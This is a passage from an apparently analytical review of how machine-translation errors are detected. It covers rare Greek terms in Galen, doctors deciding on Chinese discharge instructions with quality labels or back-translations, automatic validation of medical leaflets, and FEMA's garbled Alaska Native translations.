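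A project would normally publish one translation of each passage instead of three, which would leave about 180 of the 537 errors if the models were equally accurate. But in the labelled sample, which had roughly a thousand translations from each model, the panel found 119 major errors in Qwen's translations, 57 in Grok's and 31 in DeepSeek's. Choosing the most accurate model could therefore remove many errors before the expert reads anything.

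Using the stronger judges to choose what the expert reads should leave fewer errors, but it is unclear how many fewer. The fifth of the 3,000 labelled items that they ranked riskiest contained 94.7% of the sample's major errors, but the sample has unusually many obvious failures. Ranking by novelty plus disagreement found 71.0% of major errors in the sample but an estimated 60.6% in the full collection, so the judges' figure would probably be lower there too.

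Having all three judges score every translation would take about 139,000 requests. To save money, Metzger proposes using novelty and disagreement to choose which translations the judges score, though the study did not test the whole sequence. If that first step passes on only a fifth of the translations, the remaining 537 errors are in translations the judges never score.

### Rare words in Galen's Greek

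Metzger included rare words in the novelty score partly because of *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, a study of AI translations of the Greek physician Galen. In it, Zainaldin and colleagues had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT translate 20 passages of about 220 words each. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory, and ten from a book of drug recipes that had never appeared in English.

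Here people marked the errors. At least two specialists examined each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had written it, then met to settle their differences. They compared the English with the Greek instead of a reference translation and calculated a score:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

A single critical error in a passage of 225 words lowers the score by about 11 points. The average score was 95.2 for *On Mixtures* and 79.9 for the drug recipes, but two recipe passages caused most of the difference. ChatGPT made 13 critical errors in one of them and scored 0. Without these two passages, the average for the recipes was 91.4.

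The two passages named many minerals, plants and other ingredients that seldom occur in Greek literature. The researchers counted the words that were missing from a 10-million-word collection of Greek texts or appeared in it fewer than 50 times. These rare words made up about 40% of each of the two passages but less than 24% of every other passage. Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and the average score was −0.97. It weakens to −0.71 without the two extreme passages, and with only eight passages left, it is hard to tell how much a small increase in rare words matters.

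According to the published counts, a reviewer who read only a fifth of the ten recipe passages, the two with the most rare words, would catch 43 of the 57 critical errors. That is 75%, a larger share than choosing by novelty caught for Pali, though the sample is tiny. But 11 of the 24 unread translations would still contain a critical error, and people using those recipes could not tell which.

Automatic scores would not have helped much in spotting bad translations. ChatGPT's zero-scoring translation got 73.3 out of 100 on COMET, which compared the translations with the team's reference versions. The average for all the recipe translations was 76.3. On *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good, none of the seven automatic measures correlated meaningfully with the specialists' scores.

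Even scholars are unsure of some of the Greek terms the models got wrong, and others may be copying errors in the surviving text. But many have plain English equivalents that a specialist knows. An expert could correct those translations quickly once a count of rare words had shown which page to check.

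## Doctors deciding on translations they cannot read

When a doctor discharges a patient who reads only Chinese, there is often nobody to check the translated instructions, so the doctor has to decide alone whether to hand them over. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested how well doctors make that decision, and whether they decide better with a quality estimation (QE) label or a machine back-translation.

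Machine translation has improved since then. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters found the results accurate. Accuracy is lower in some other languages. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, but about 89% and 80% respectively in Russian. The error rates in the 2023 experiment are therefore out of date, but its findings about doctors' judgement are still useful because doctors who cannot read Chinese still cannot check a Chinese translation themselves.

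### Sixty-five doctors and 28 sentences

The researchers took 28 sentences from six real discharge notes, favouring complex sentences and words with several meanings, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. To set the true labels, three doctors who read both languages separately judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning of the English and rated its clinical risk on five levels, from insignificant to life-threatening. They then met with the lead author to settle disagreements about risk. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine of the 28 carried at least a moderate risk, a much larger share than a doctor would normally see. An earlier study of Google Translate had found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Chinese sentences.

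The 65 doctors knew no Chinese, though nearly a third of them used Google Translate at least once a month when writing discharge instructions. They first saw each English sentence with only its Chinese translation, decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they judged the same sentences again, 30 of them with a QE label and 35 with Google Translate's back-translation. The researchers told all the doctors to ignore legal liability and to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the discharge instructions with the patient. That may have made the doctors more lenient than they would be if the patient had only the printed sheet.

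The labels came from COMET-QE, which scores a translation from −1 to 1. Few doctors would know how to interpret a score of 0.09, so the researchers converted the scores into three statements: the meaning was "consistent with the source" (above 0.101), the translation retained "most of the meaning" (0.072 to 0.101), or it preserved "only some" (below 0.072). They chose these cutoffs using one bilingual doctor's judgements of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. The middle band is only 0.029 wide, so a small change in score could move a translation from the top label to the bottom one.

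To measure the doctors' performance, Mehandru and colleagues used confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

CWA = (1/S) Σ dₛ × (cₛ / 5)

S is the number of sentences, and cₛ is the doctor's confidence about sentence s. The value of dₛ is 1 if the doctor gave the patient an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one, and −1 otherwise. A wrong decision made with full confidence subtracts 1 point before averaging, and a hesitant one subtracts 0.2. Guessing scores about 0, and a doctor who decides 18 of the 28 sentences correctly, always with a confidence of 4, scores (18 − 10) × 0.8 / 28, or 0.23.

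The measure rewards doctors for knowing when they might be wrong, but it treats withholding a harmless sentence and handing over a life-threatening one as equally bad.

### Better decisions overall, fewer dangerous errors caught

The published averages appear to be CWA multiplied by 100. The doctors' average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with QE labels. With back-translations it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. Both groups saw the sentences twice, so the second look probably does not explain the QE group's improvement.

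On the dangerous sentences, the back-translation group did far better. The paper gives results for six of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with QE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
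| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Drugs for epileptic seizures | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

On average, 87% of the back-translation group decided correctly about these sentences, compared with 46% of the QE group.

Some of the errors came from COMET-QE, which had labelled two of the nine harmful translations as consistent with the source. But the doctors also trusted its middle label too much. That label means that most of the meaning survived, but a translation can keep most of the meaning and still lose the dose. Both high-risk translations had this label, and about half the QE group or more would have shared them. If the doctors had shared only the translations labelled "consistent", they would have withheld seven of the nine harmful ones, but also five adequate ones.

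The life-threatening sentence was about a patient with "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures", seizures that occur despite treatment. The recommendation was to resume the drugs zonisamide and carbamazepine and add "1 week of clonazepam bridge". A bridge is a short course of one drug that protects the patient until the others take effect. According to a human translator, the diagnosis became "seizure of seizure" in Chinese, and the third drug became "Clonazepam-am-bridge". A patient might not recognise the drug or understand what it was for.

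COMET-QE gave this translation its lowest label, but a fifth of the QE group would still have handed it over, compared with 3% of the back-translation group. The label indicates that some of the meaning is missing but not which part, whereas a back-translation can show a doctor that a drug name is wrong.

Doctors who used back-translation did worse than the QE group on the adequate translations, so some of their success with dangerous sentences may have come from distrusting translations in general. A doctor who rejected every translation would catch all nine harmful ones but would also reject all the adequate ones. The QE group was more confident about using its system in clinical work, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the back-translation group.

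Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the labels with back-translation. One way would be for doctors to withhold any translation without the top label and read back-translations of the rest. In this experiment, that would have left 14 back-translations to read, including those of the two harmful translations that COMET-QE had passed. The researchers did not test such a procedure.

### Four kinds of help for a Spanish translation

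In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared more kinds of help, this time with members of the public. They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant imagined passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translated sentences, participants chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", first unaided and then with one kind of help.

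The sentences came from human translations into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. Five bilingual annotators labelled 40 of them, and the researchers kept 20 on which the annotators largely agreed. Ten were safe to share, including five with slight flaws such as a misspelling. Of the ten unsafe ones, six changed the meaning of a word or phrase, two left something out, one added new information and one altered the strength of a word.

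One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish text, and another read a short assessment by the language model Llama 3. A third saw a back-translation by Google Translate. The fourth saw a table of questions and answers made with AskQE, the program described earlier.

To make the table, a language model first breaks the English sentence into separate facts, and a second program discards any fact that the sentence does not support. Llama 3 then writes questions that cover the remaining facts, and answers them from both the English and the back-translated Spanish. Suppose the English reads "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold", and the Spanish has changed "mild" to "severe". The table might look like this:

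| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Very severe symptoms |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold |

The first pair of answers would appear in blue because they differ, and the second in orange because they match. The reader still has to decide whether a difference matters. Ki and colleagues also tried a version of AskQE that answered questions directly from the translation, without a back-translation. It was worse at telling serious errors from minor ones.

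All four groups made better decisions with help, although the improvement from highlighting could be chance.

| Kind of help | Correct unaided | Correct with help | Right decisions changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% |

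The paper reports gains of 18.7% for back-translation and 16.1% for the table, relative to starting accuracy, or about 11 percentage points each. The table group finished with the highest accuracy but had also started with the highest, and its final lead over the back-translation group was not statistically significant. The results provide little evidence that the questions add much to the back-translation they depend on.

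The last column shows what Ki and colleagues call over-reliance. Each group made 360 decisions. The written assessments led people to correct 69 wrong decisions, compared with 68 each for the back-translations and tables. But they also led people to change 48 right decisions to wrong ones, compared with 26 for back-translations and 28 for tables. Llama 3's verdicts were persuasive whether or not they were correct, and participants rated them just as helpful as the back-translations and tables. Participants liked the highlights less, and one called it "so pointless" to mark words they could not read.

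People were better at recognising safe translations than unsafe ones. Unaided, they judged 73% of the safe translations correctly but only 51% of the unsafe ones, about the same as guessing. With the question-and-answer table, the figures rose to 85% and 69%.

In ordinary use, most translations are sound, so these rates would produce many false alarms. If ten of 100 translated sentences were unsafe, people using the table would send about seven of them for bilingual review, along with 14 safe ones. The other three unsafe sentences would reach the neighbour without review. This is reasonable if a bilingual reviewer has time to check 21 sentences, but of little use if there is no reviewer.

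Natural errors may also be harder to spot than inserted ones. When Ki and colleagues ran AskQE on biomedical texts with natural errors, the average overlap between the two sets of answers was 0.74 for translations with only neutral remarks and 0.69 for those with critical errors. With inserted errors, the gap between misspellings and changes of meaning was more than six times as large.

### Errors that disappear on the way back

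Back-translation did well in both experiments, although specialists in machine translation had long advised against it. Somers (2005) argued against it in *Round-Trip Translation* because a flaw in the result may come from either the forward or the back translation, and because a bad translation can come back looking perfect. One online system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", and then back into "tit for tat". Even two good human translators would not reproduce the original word for word, so some difference is normal.

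Somers tested back-translation by putting four texts of about 100 sentences through five free translation systems and back. The BLEU scores of the translations and back-translations were practically uncorrelated (−0.04). With another word-matching measure the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered much too weak to be useful. The systems of the time often translated word for word when they could not analyse a sentence, so the original words could return even if the translation was nonsense. Somers admitted that both measures reward matching words regardless of sense, and wanted to repeat the test with human judges.

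The two later experiments used human judges, but they tested single sentences rather than whole systems. On the six dangerous Chinese translations, between 71% and 97% of the back-translation group decided correctly, so back-translation cannot have hidden most of those errors. But only 31% decided correctly on a sentence about avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin. Back-translation may have hidden that error, or the doctors may have seen it and thought it too slight to matter, since the bilingual doctors had rated the risk as mild.

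Somers's point about not knowing which translation went wrong fits the doctors' results better. One sentence began "You were in the hospital because you had a loss of consciousness" and came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the odd English may not mean the Chinese is wrong. A doctor has no way to know this and may withhold a sound translation, which could be why back-translation improved the doctors' overall score so little.

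The Spanish experiment had less of this problem. People who saw back-translations held back 20% of the safe translations, compared with 27% for participants without help. The safe translations were human work with at most a slight flaw, so Google Translate was back-translating clean Spanish. But people with back-translations still passed 38% of the unsafe ones. The paper does not distinguish between errors that the back-translation hid and visible errors that people missed.

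Back-translation may hide fewer errors with newer models. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, translated English texts through chains of four languages and back, including sentences designed to exploit the weaknesses Somers described, such as idioms and ambiguous words. When told to translate faithfully, the stronger models often kept an awkward phrase instead of repairing it, so the fault remained visible in the final English. The researchers conclude that modern models largely overcome the old objections. That seems too strong, because they saw this pattern by inspecting examples and did not have speakers of the languages rate the intermediate translations. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests language models using back-translation in 29 languages, still lists as a limitation that the method mixes errors from the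 two translations.

### What changes in a smaller language

Chinese and Spanish are among the best-resourced languages, so Google Translate was competent in both directions. Spanish also shares many words with English, which may have helped even participants who knew no Spanish. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to languages with little training data.

Back-translation is much less dependable for poorly resourced languages. In tests by Skorobogat and colleagues, which passed texts through a chain of languages and back, the best model's final text was acceptable 97% of the time when the languages were well resourced. When the chain included Hausa and Amharic or Quechua and Guarani, the rate was 59%, and the next best model's was only 32%. Errors build up over a chain, so translating only into Quechua and back should give better results. But suppose ten of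 100 translations are harmful, and translating back garbles 40 of the 90 sound ones. A doctor who rejects every translation that looks wrong when translated back will reject 40 good ones to stop at most ten bad ones.

When back-translating, a weak model may also fill in a stock phrase such as "take one tablet twice a day with food" from memory, as it might a familiar Bible verse, and so hide a translation error from the doctor. A question-and-answer table would not reveal the error either, because its second set of answers comes from the same back-translation.

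Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment in a low-resource language. The nearest study is an earlier one, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021). In it, 52 English speakers wrote messages for online forms in Czech and Estonian, which almost none of them could read. They could reword the English until they were satisfied. In one case, the Czech translation of "I teach my son English" used the word for an Englishman, and adding "language" after "English" fixed it.

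Seeing a back-translation raised the writers' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers did not rate the resulting translations significantly higher. Across the experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with overall quality (0.14). Most of the translations were already good, which left little room for improvement. To imitate a language with fewer resources, the researchers trained one of their Czech systems on five million sentence pairs. Meta's researchers set the limit for a low-resource language at a fifth of that, so the test was easier than one with a low-resource language would have been.

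A study of museum visitors gives little reason to expect patients to catch translation errors that their doctors miss. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to retrace a Spanish speaker's steps using her translated messages. Like patients, the visitors read the translation in a language they knew. In one message, the speaker described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation was an instruction to "write" them. Visitors with good Spanish noticed the errors, but the 63 who knew no Spanish did not, even when the English was visibly clumsy. Only about 20 of those 63 were shown each type of error, so the study could have missed a modest ability to notice them. The visitors who knew no Spanish often relied on a translation because they had no way to assess it, rather than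 because they believed it.

The doctors' experiment would be difficult to repeat in a language like K'iche' because it needed three bilingual doctors to say which translations were dangerous. Researchers could instead adapt the method Taira and colleagues used for Armenian and have several native speakers separately explain each translation. The labels would be less certain than those for Chinese, but good enough to show whether back-translation still exposes the worst errors.

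## Medical documents tested without bilingual readers

Ideally, a hospital that wants to know how well AI translates its leaflets into Haitian Creole would ask people who read both languages to mark the errors. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, tested medical translations without such readers. In the Chinese experiment, doctors read the back-translations themselves, but here programs did all the comparing. The researchers conclude that leading models "reliably preserve medical meaning" in both large and small languages.

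The researchers chose 22 patient leaflets, half from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about vaccines and half from the American Cancer Society about cancer. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 each translated them into Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. This produced 702 translations instead of 704 because a content filter stopped Kimi twice. The researchers class Tagalog and Haitian Creole as low-resource because each makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. But all 22 leaflets have professional translations in both languages, so Tagalog and Haitian Creole are much better served than a language like K'iche'.

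### Five layers of evidence

The study has five tests, or "layers", each meant to address a doubt the previous one leaves open. The most basic doubt is whether the meaning survives translation at all. To test this, each model translated its own work back into English without seeing the original, and the embedding model LaBSE compared the two English texts. Average similarity ranged from 0.921 for Gemini to 0.987 for Claude, and the researchers count anything above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning.

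The two language groups, high- and low-resource, had averages of 0.948 and 0.952. The higher average appears to belong to the low-resource group, judging by the figures for individual languages. The p-value was 0.066, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15. Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that failing to detect a difference does not prove the two groups equivalent. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that the real one is probably smaller.

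A bad translation can become good English when translated back, as "tit for tat" did from Portuguese. The next layer therefore compares the AI translations directly with the professional ones. The four models' average COMET scores were almost identical, from 0.871 to 0.876, but this time the low-resource languages scored clearly lower, at 0.837 compared with 0.879. In these languages, the models may make more mistakes or phrase things less like a professional, and COMET itself may be less reliable.

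Back-translation may also miss a model's errors when the same model translates in both directions. For example, a model that always uses the wrong word for "rash" in Tagalog may translate that word back as "rash". To test this, the researchers had other models do the back-translation and compared 1,550 matched pairs of scores. The average change was only −0.0009.

That average combines a fall of 0.011 for Claude's translations with small rises for Kimi's and Gemini's. Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat the rises as evidence against circularity, but a switch to a better back-translator could also have caused them. The professional translations offer a rough way to separate the two explanations, since every model back-translated those too. Claude and GPT-5.1 scored about 0.013 higher than Gemini on them, so Gemini's own translations should have gained about that much when Claude and GPT-5.1 back-translated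 them instead. They gained only 0.003. The missing 0.01 may be the advantage Gemini had from back-translating its own work. The same calculation gives about 0.003 or less, in either direction, for the other three models. So the researchers seem to be right that this kind of circularity had little effect on the scores. The test would not reveal an error that all the models repair in the same way, for example because they all know the vaccine leaflet.

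The fourth layer compares the models' translations with each other, without back-translation. Average agreement was 0.946 on LaBSE, with Haitian Creole lowest at 0.934. The researchers argue that a model with systematic errors would have stood out from the others. The audit of Pali translations gives this some support, because in most passages with major errors, only one model's version had such an error. However, the models are less independent than the argument requires. The study sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl because so many language models are trained on it, and the web also contains the published translations of these leaflets. If all four models learned the same wrong term from the same pages, their translations would agree and the comparison would not reveal the error.

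The last layer deals with English words left in the translation. Medical Tagalog often keeps words such as "chemotherapy", which come back unchanged and could raise the score even though they were never translated. From a list of 213 English medical terms, the Tagalog translations kept 68%, the Haitian Creole 24% and the Spanish 21%. Across the two low-resource languages, the correlation between the share of terms kept and the LaBSE score was 0.018, practically zero.

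But this figure combines two languages, and the correlation was −0.38 in Haitian Creole and +0.19 in Tagalog. The Tagalog result could be chance (p = 0.079), but it is positive, as the worry predicts, and Tagalog is where the worry was greatest. A correlation within Tagalog would also miss any boost that all the Tagalog translations shared. English terms can be a problem for patients, too. The medical translators in the study by Wu and colleagues called text potentially harmful when it left an acronym unexplained, yet an English acronym comes through back-translation unchanged.

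### Why professional translations scored lower

Each model also back-translated the professional translations to provide a benchmark. The table compares the professional translations with the models' own on LaBSE and on the word-overlap score BLEU.

| Model | LaBSE, own translation | LaBSE, professional translation | BLEU, own translation | BLEU, professional translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.942 | 68.7 | 54.7 |
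| GPT-5.1 | 0.957 | 0.940 | 64.3 | 55.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.921 | 0.928 | 61.5 | 48.3 |

Three of the four models scored higher than the professionals on LaBSE, and all four did on BLEU. The more likely reason is that the models translate more literally, so more of the original wording reappears when the text is translated back, though they may actually translate better. A professional might replace "adverse reaction" with an everyday phrase for feeling ill after the injection, which would help the patient but lower the score. If the models are more literal, the difference between 0.94 and 0.99 reflects how easily a text translates back more than how well it serves its readers.

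Memorisation could also raise the models' scores, since the leaflets are public. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the sentences in ten documents and repeating the process. Scores did not change significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and language, though Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%. Shuffling leaves each sentence intact, so a model that had memorised the leaflet sentence by sentence could still recall the translations. Bloomz, described earlier, recalled memorised translations even when researchers had reworded the source sentences.

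### Would LaBSE notice a changed dose?

The best direct evidence comes from the Greek sentence pairs that Kalogeros and colleagues built. LaBSE scored the correct translation higher than the faulty one in 93% of the negation pairs and 98% of the number pairs, but the differences were small. A changed negation lowered the score by 0.023 on average and a changed number by 0.048. Anyaegbuna and colleagues regard a difference of 0.05 as meaningful, so the typical reversed instruction would not count as a meaningful change by their rule, even in a single sentence.

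The effect would be much smaller in a whole leaflet. If the score for a 40-sentence leaflet were the average of its sentence scores, one lost "not" would lower it by about 0.0006, less than the 0.0009 change that the researchers took to mean that switching back-translators made no real difference.

LaBSE may not have processed the whole leaflet. By default, it uses only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and ignores the rest. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) avoids this by splitting long texts into 250-word windows and averaging their vectors. Anyaegbuna and colleagues do not describe a similar step. If they used the default setting, a wrong dose on the second page could not have affected the score. One of their own checks is consistent with this: when they compared English documents with copies whose sentences had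 been shuffled, the LaBSE score was only 0.81. Shuffling brings different sentences to the front, so a program that processed only the opening would be comparing different text. LaBSE could also be sensitive to the order of sentences.

In *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), LaBSE's developers suspected that training the model on pairs of translations had made it good at recognising equivalent sentences but poor at distinguishing fine degrees of overlap in meaning.

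Other embedding models have similar problems. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested 60 of them on English sentences with small changes. Most of the models trained on the widest mix of data rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a copy with one word replaced by a synonym. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three models gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.96, and the highest came from the model trained on medical text. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that 13 models averaged 0.54 on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where guessing scores 0.5. LaBSE did far better on the Greek numbers, so this result may not apply to it.

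BERTScore, which the five-layer study uses alongside LaBSE and COMET, can also miss serious errors. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of English and French medical text, reports that BERTScore and BLEU remain high when a sentence's meaning is reversed. In one example, a model changed pneumonia to a urinary tract infection but left the rest of the sentence, about the antibiotics, almost intact.

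Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that embedding scores may miss invented dosages or the difference between "take" and "do not take". They recommend that bilingual clinicians review a random sample, and say their data cannot justify relaxing the US requirement for human review. These statements are much more cautious than their conclusion that the models "reliably" preserve medical meaning.

### How health research uses back-translation

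The five-layer study supports its first layer by citing the established use of back-translation in health research, where it is mainly used for questionnaires. A clinician who has no suitable quality-of-life questionnaire in the local language can write a new one or adapt an existing one. Adapting one lets researchers compare patients across countries, which *Guidelines for Translation and Cultural Equivalency of Instruments* (2013) gives as the purpose of such work. The comparison is valid only if each question means the same thing in all the versions, and the researchers running an international study can rarely read them all.

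Back-translation lets the original developers check how their questions have changed, but health researchers did not rely on it alone. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993), an early set of guidelines, combined it with committee review and a trial run. *Translation, cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the Urdu version*, a paper on a knee questionnaire, describes a typical procedure. Two native English speakers who have not seen the original, and who ideally have no medical background, translate the Urdu back into English. A committee that includes a methodologist, a health professional, a language specialist and all the translators then compares every version. In *Assessing HPV-related quality of life among Iranian women*, a similar procedure for a Persian questionnaire ends with the original developer reviewing the back-translation.

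*Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* describes an experiment that separated the effects of back-translation and an expert committee. Researchers made four French translations of an English questionnaire, using both steps, either one alone, or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared the translations with the original and ranked the committee's versions best. The researchers concluded that back-translation had a moderate impact, while the committee helped to ensure accurate content.

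They also gave the versions at random to about 4,000 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes. The patients' questionnaire answers showed no statistically significant differences between the translations. The bilingual readers had noticed differences in accuracy that did not show up in these answers.

The experiment covers only one questionnaire and two large languages, but its result raises doubts about the five-layer study's method, which keeps the back-translation and leaves out the committee. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics*, a recent test of AI on another health questionnaire, also relied on automatic scores. It supports using AI for the large European languages it tested, but says that expert linguists may still need to review the translations.

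### What bilingual reviewers found

Studies with bilingual reviewers are less reassuring about small languages. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two tools with professional translators on 20 standardised sets of instructions for children's families. In Spanish and Portuguese, the tools and the professionals received similar ratings. In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations and 23.3% of Google's contained potentially clinically significant errors, compared with 8.3% of the professional ones.

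In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. They divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators graded each section without knowing whether a person or Microsoft's Azure AI Translator had produced it. When the translators were unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided. The table shows the share of sections with an error likely to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

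| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One harmful error changed an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into an instruction to check a test tube. Another translation left out the sentence telling a child with worsening symptoms to take rescue medication. The professional translators also made at least one clinically important error in 20 of the 34 Chinese sets. Professional translations are therefore an imperfect standard, though hospitals may translate routine instructions less carefully than the American Cancer Society translates its leaflets.

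Martos and colleagues also set a margin in advance, which the five-layer study did not do. They would accept the AI as no worse than the professionals only if the whole confidence interval for the difference stayed below 0.2 on a five-point scale. The AI passed on the accuracy and completeness of the Spanish translations, where the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.19. It failed on how well they kept the substance and connotations of the original, where the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.20, even though the difference was not statistically significant.

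For *Evaluating Human-in-the-Loop Strategies* (2025), Brewster, Tse and colleagues had 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate translations in six languages. ChatGPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations and 3.9 for ChatGPT translations corrected by professional linguists. Across all six languages, correcting a translation took 7.1 minutes on average, while translating from scratch took 16.8. Correction saved the least time in Armenian, where there was little difference between the two.

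The amount of digital text in a language is only a rough guide to the risk. ChatGPT-4o did about as well as the professionals in Bengali, which researchers have often counted as low-resource. Russian has far more digital text than Bengali, but the AI translations that Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested were weaker in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese. The researchers still put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less.

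These results do not directly contradict the five-layer study, because the systems were older and the texts were often harder. Azure AI Translator is not a large language model, and the hospital chose it partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent text. Newer models have improved on small languages. *OpenWHO* (2025), which tested translation of health material into low-resource languages, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.79 points higher on letter overlap than the largest version of Meta's NLLB. Anyaegbuna and colleagues may therefore be right that Haitian Creole translation has improved substantially since the 2024 study. Their LaBSE scores are weak evidence of this, though, because Haitian Creole scores slightly above Spanish on LaBSE, while the low-resource languages trail the others on COMET.

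Some of the same researchers argue for a stricter standard in another 2026 paper. According to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, they want developers to show that patients understand an AI translation at least as well as a certified human translation. For underrepresented languages, they want independent groups to run the studies before hospitals use the tools.

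A cheaper way to find out how much the five-layer scores mean would be to back-translate the Somali sections that the Seattle translators have already graded and score them with LaBSE. If the sections with harmful errors also scored above 0.92, a hospital could learn very little from a score of 0.955 for Haitian Creole.

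## Disaster-aid forms in Alaska and US rules on human review

The Seattle researchers found the errors in the Somali instructions by asking people who read Somali. In autumn 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles US disaster relief, published nonsensical translations of aid information into two Alaska Native languages, apparently without asking any speaker to read them first.

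### What FEMA published

The remnants of Typhoon Merbok hit Alaska's west coast in September 2022 and destroyed homes, fish camps and hunting gear. FEMA hired Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, to translate instructions for claiming financial help into Iñupiaq and Yugtun, the Central Yup'ik dialect. About 3,000 people in Alaska speak Iñupiaq and about 10,000 speak Central Yup'ik.

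Some of the translations arrived two weeks late, and they looked wrong even to people who could not read them. In *Lost in translation*, a report by KYUK, the public radio station in Bethel, FEMA spokesperson Tom Kempton said he had been suspicious from the beginning and called the Iñupiaq texts "hieroglyphic". One brochure used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, although Iñupiaq uses a largely Latin alphabet. Two Inuktitut speakers in Canada could not understand it either. FEMA still put translations on its website and sent them to at least two radio stations and two newspapers.

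FEMA had other warnings before KYUK reported the story in January 2023. Staff from Alaska's congressional delegation received the faulty Iñupiaq translation at a large gathering of Alaska Natives the previous October, and two of the delegation's offices told FEMA that the translations had many problems. KYUK's translator, Julia Jimmie, who grew up speaking Yup'ik, could not understand the Yugtun texts.

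Where the English news release had "State News Desk", the supposed Yup'ik translation read "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". Another passage gave *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023) its title. Someone had copied the phrases from interviews and folklore that Ekaterina Rubtsova collected in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. Gary Holton, a linguist who spent 20 years documenting Alaska Native languages, found the matches by searching her collection, which is available online. Rubtsova's interviewees spoke a language related to Central Yup'ik, but speakers of Siberian Yupik could not make sense of FEMA's documents either.

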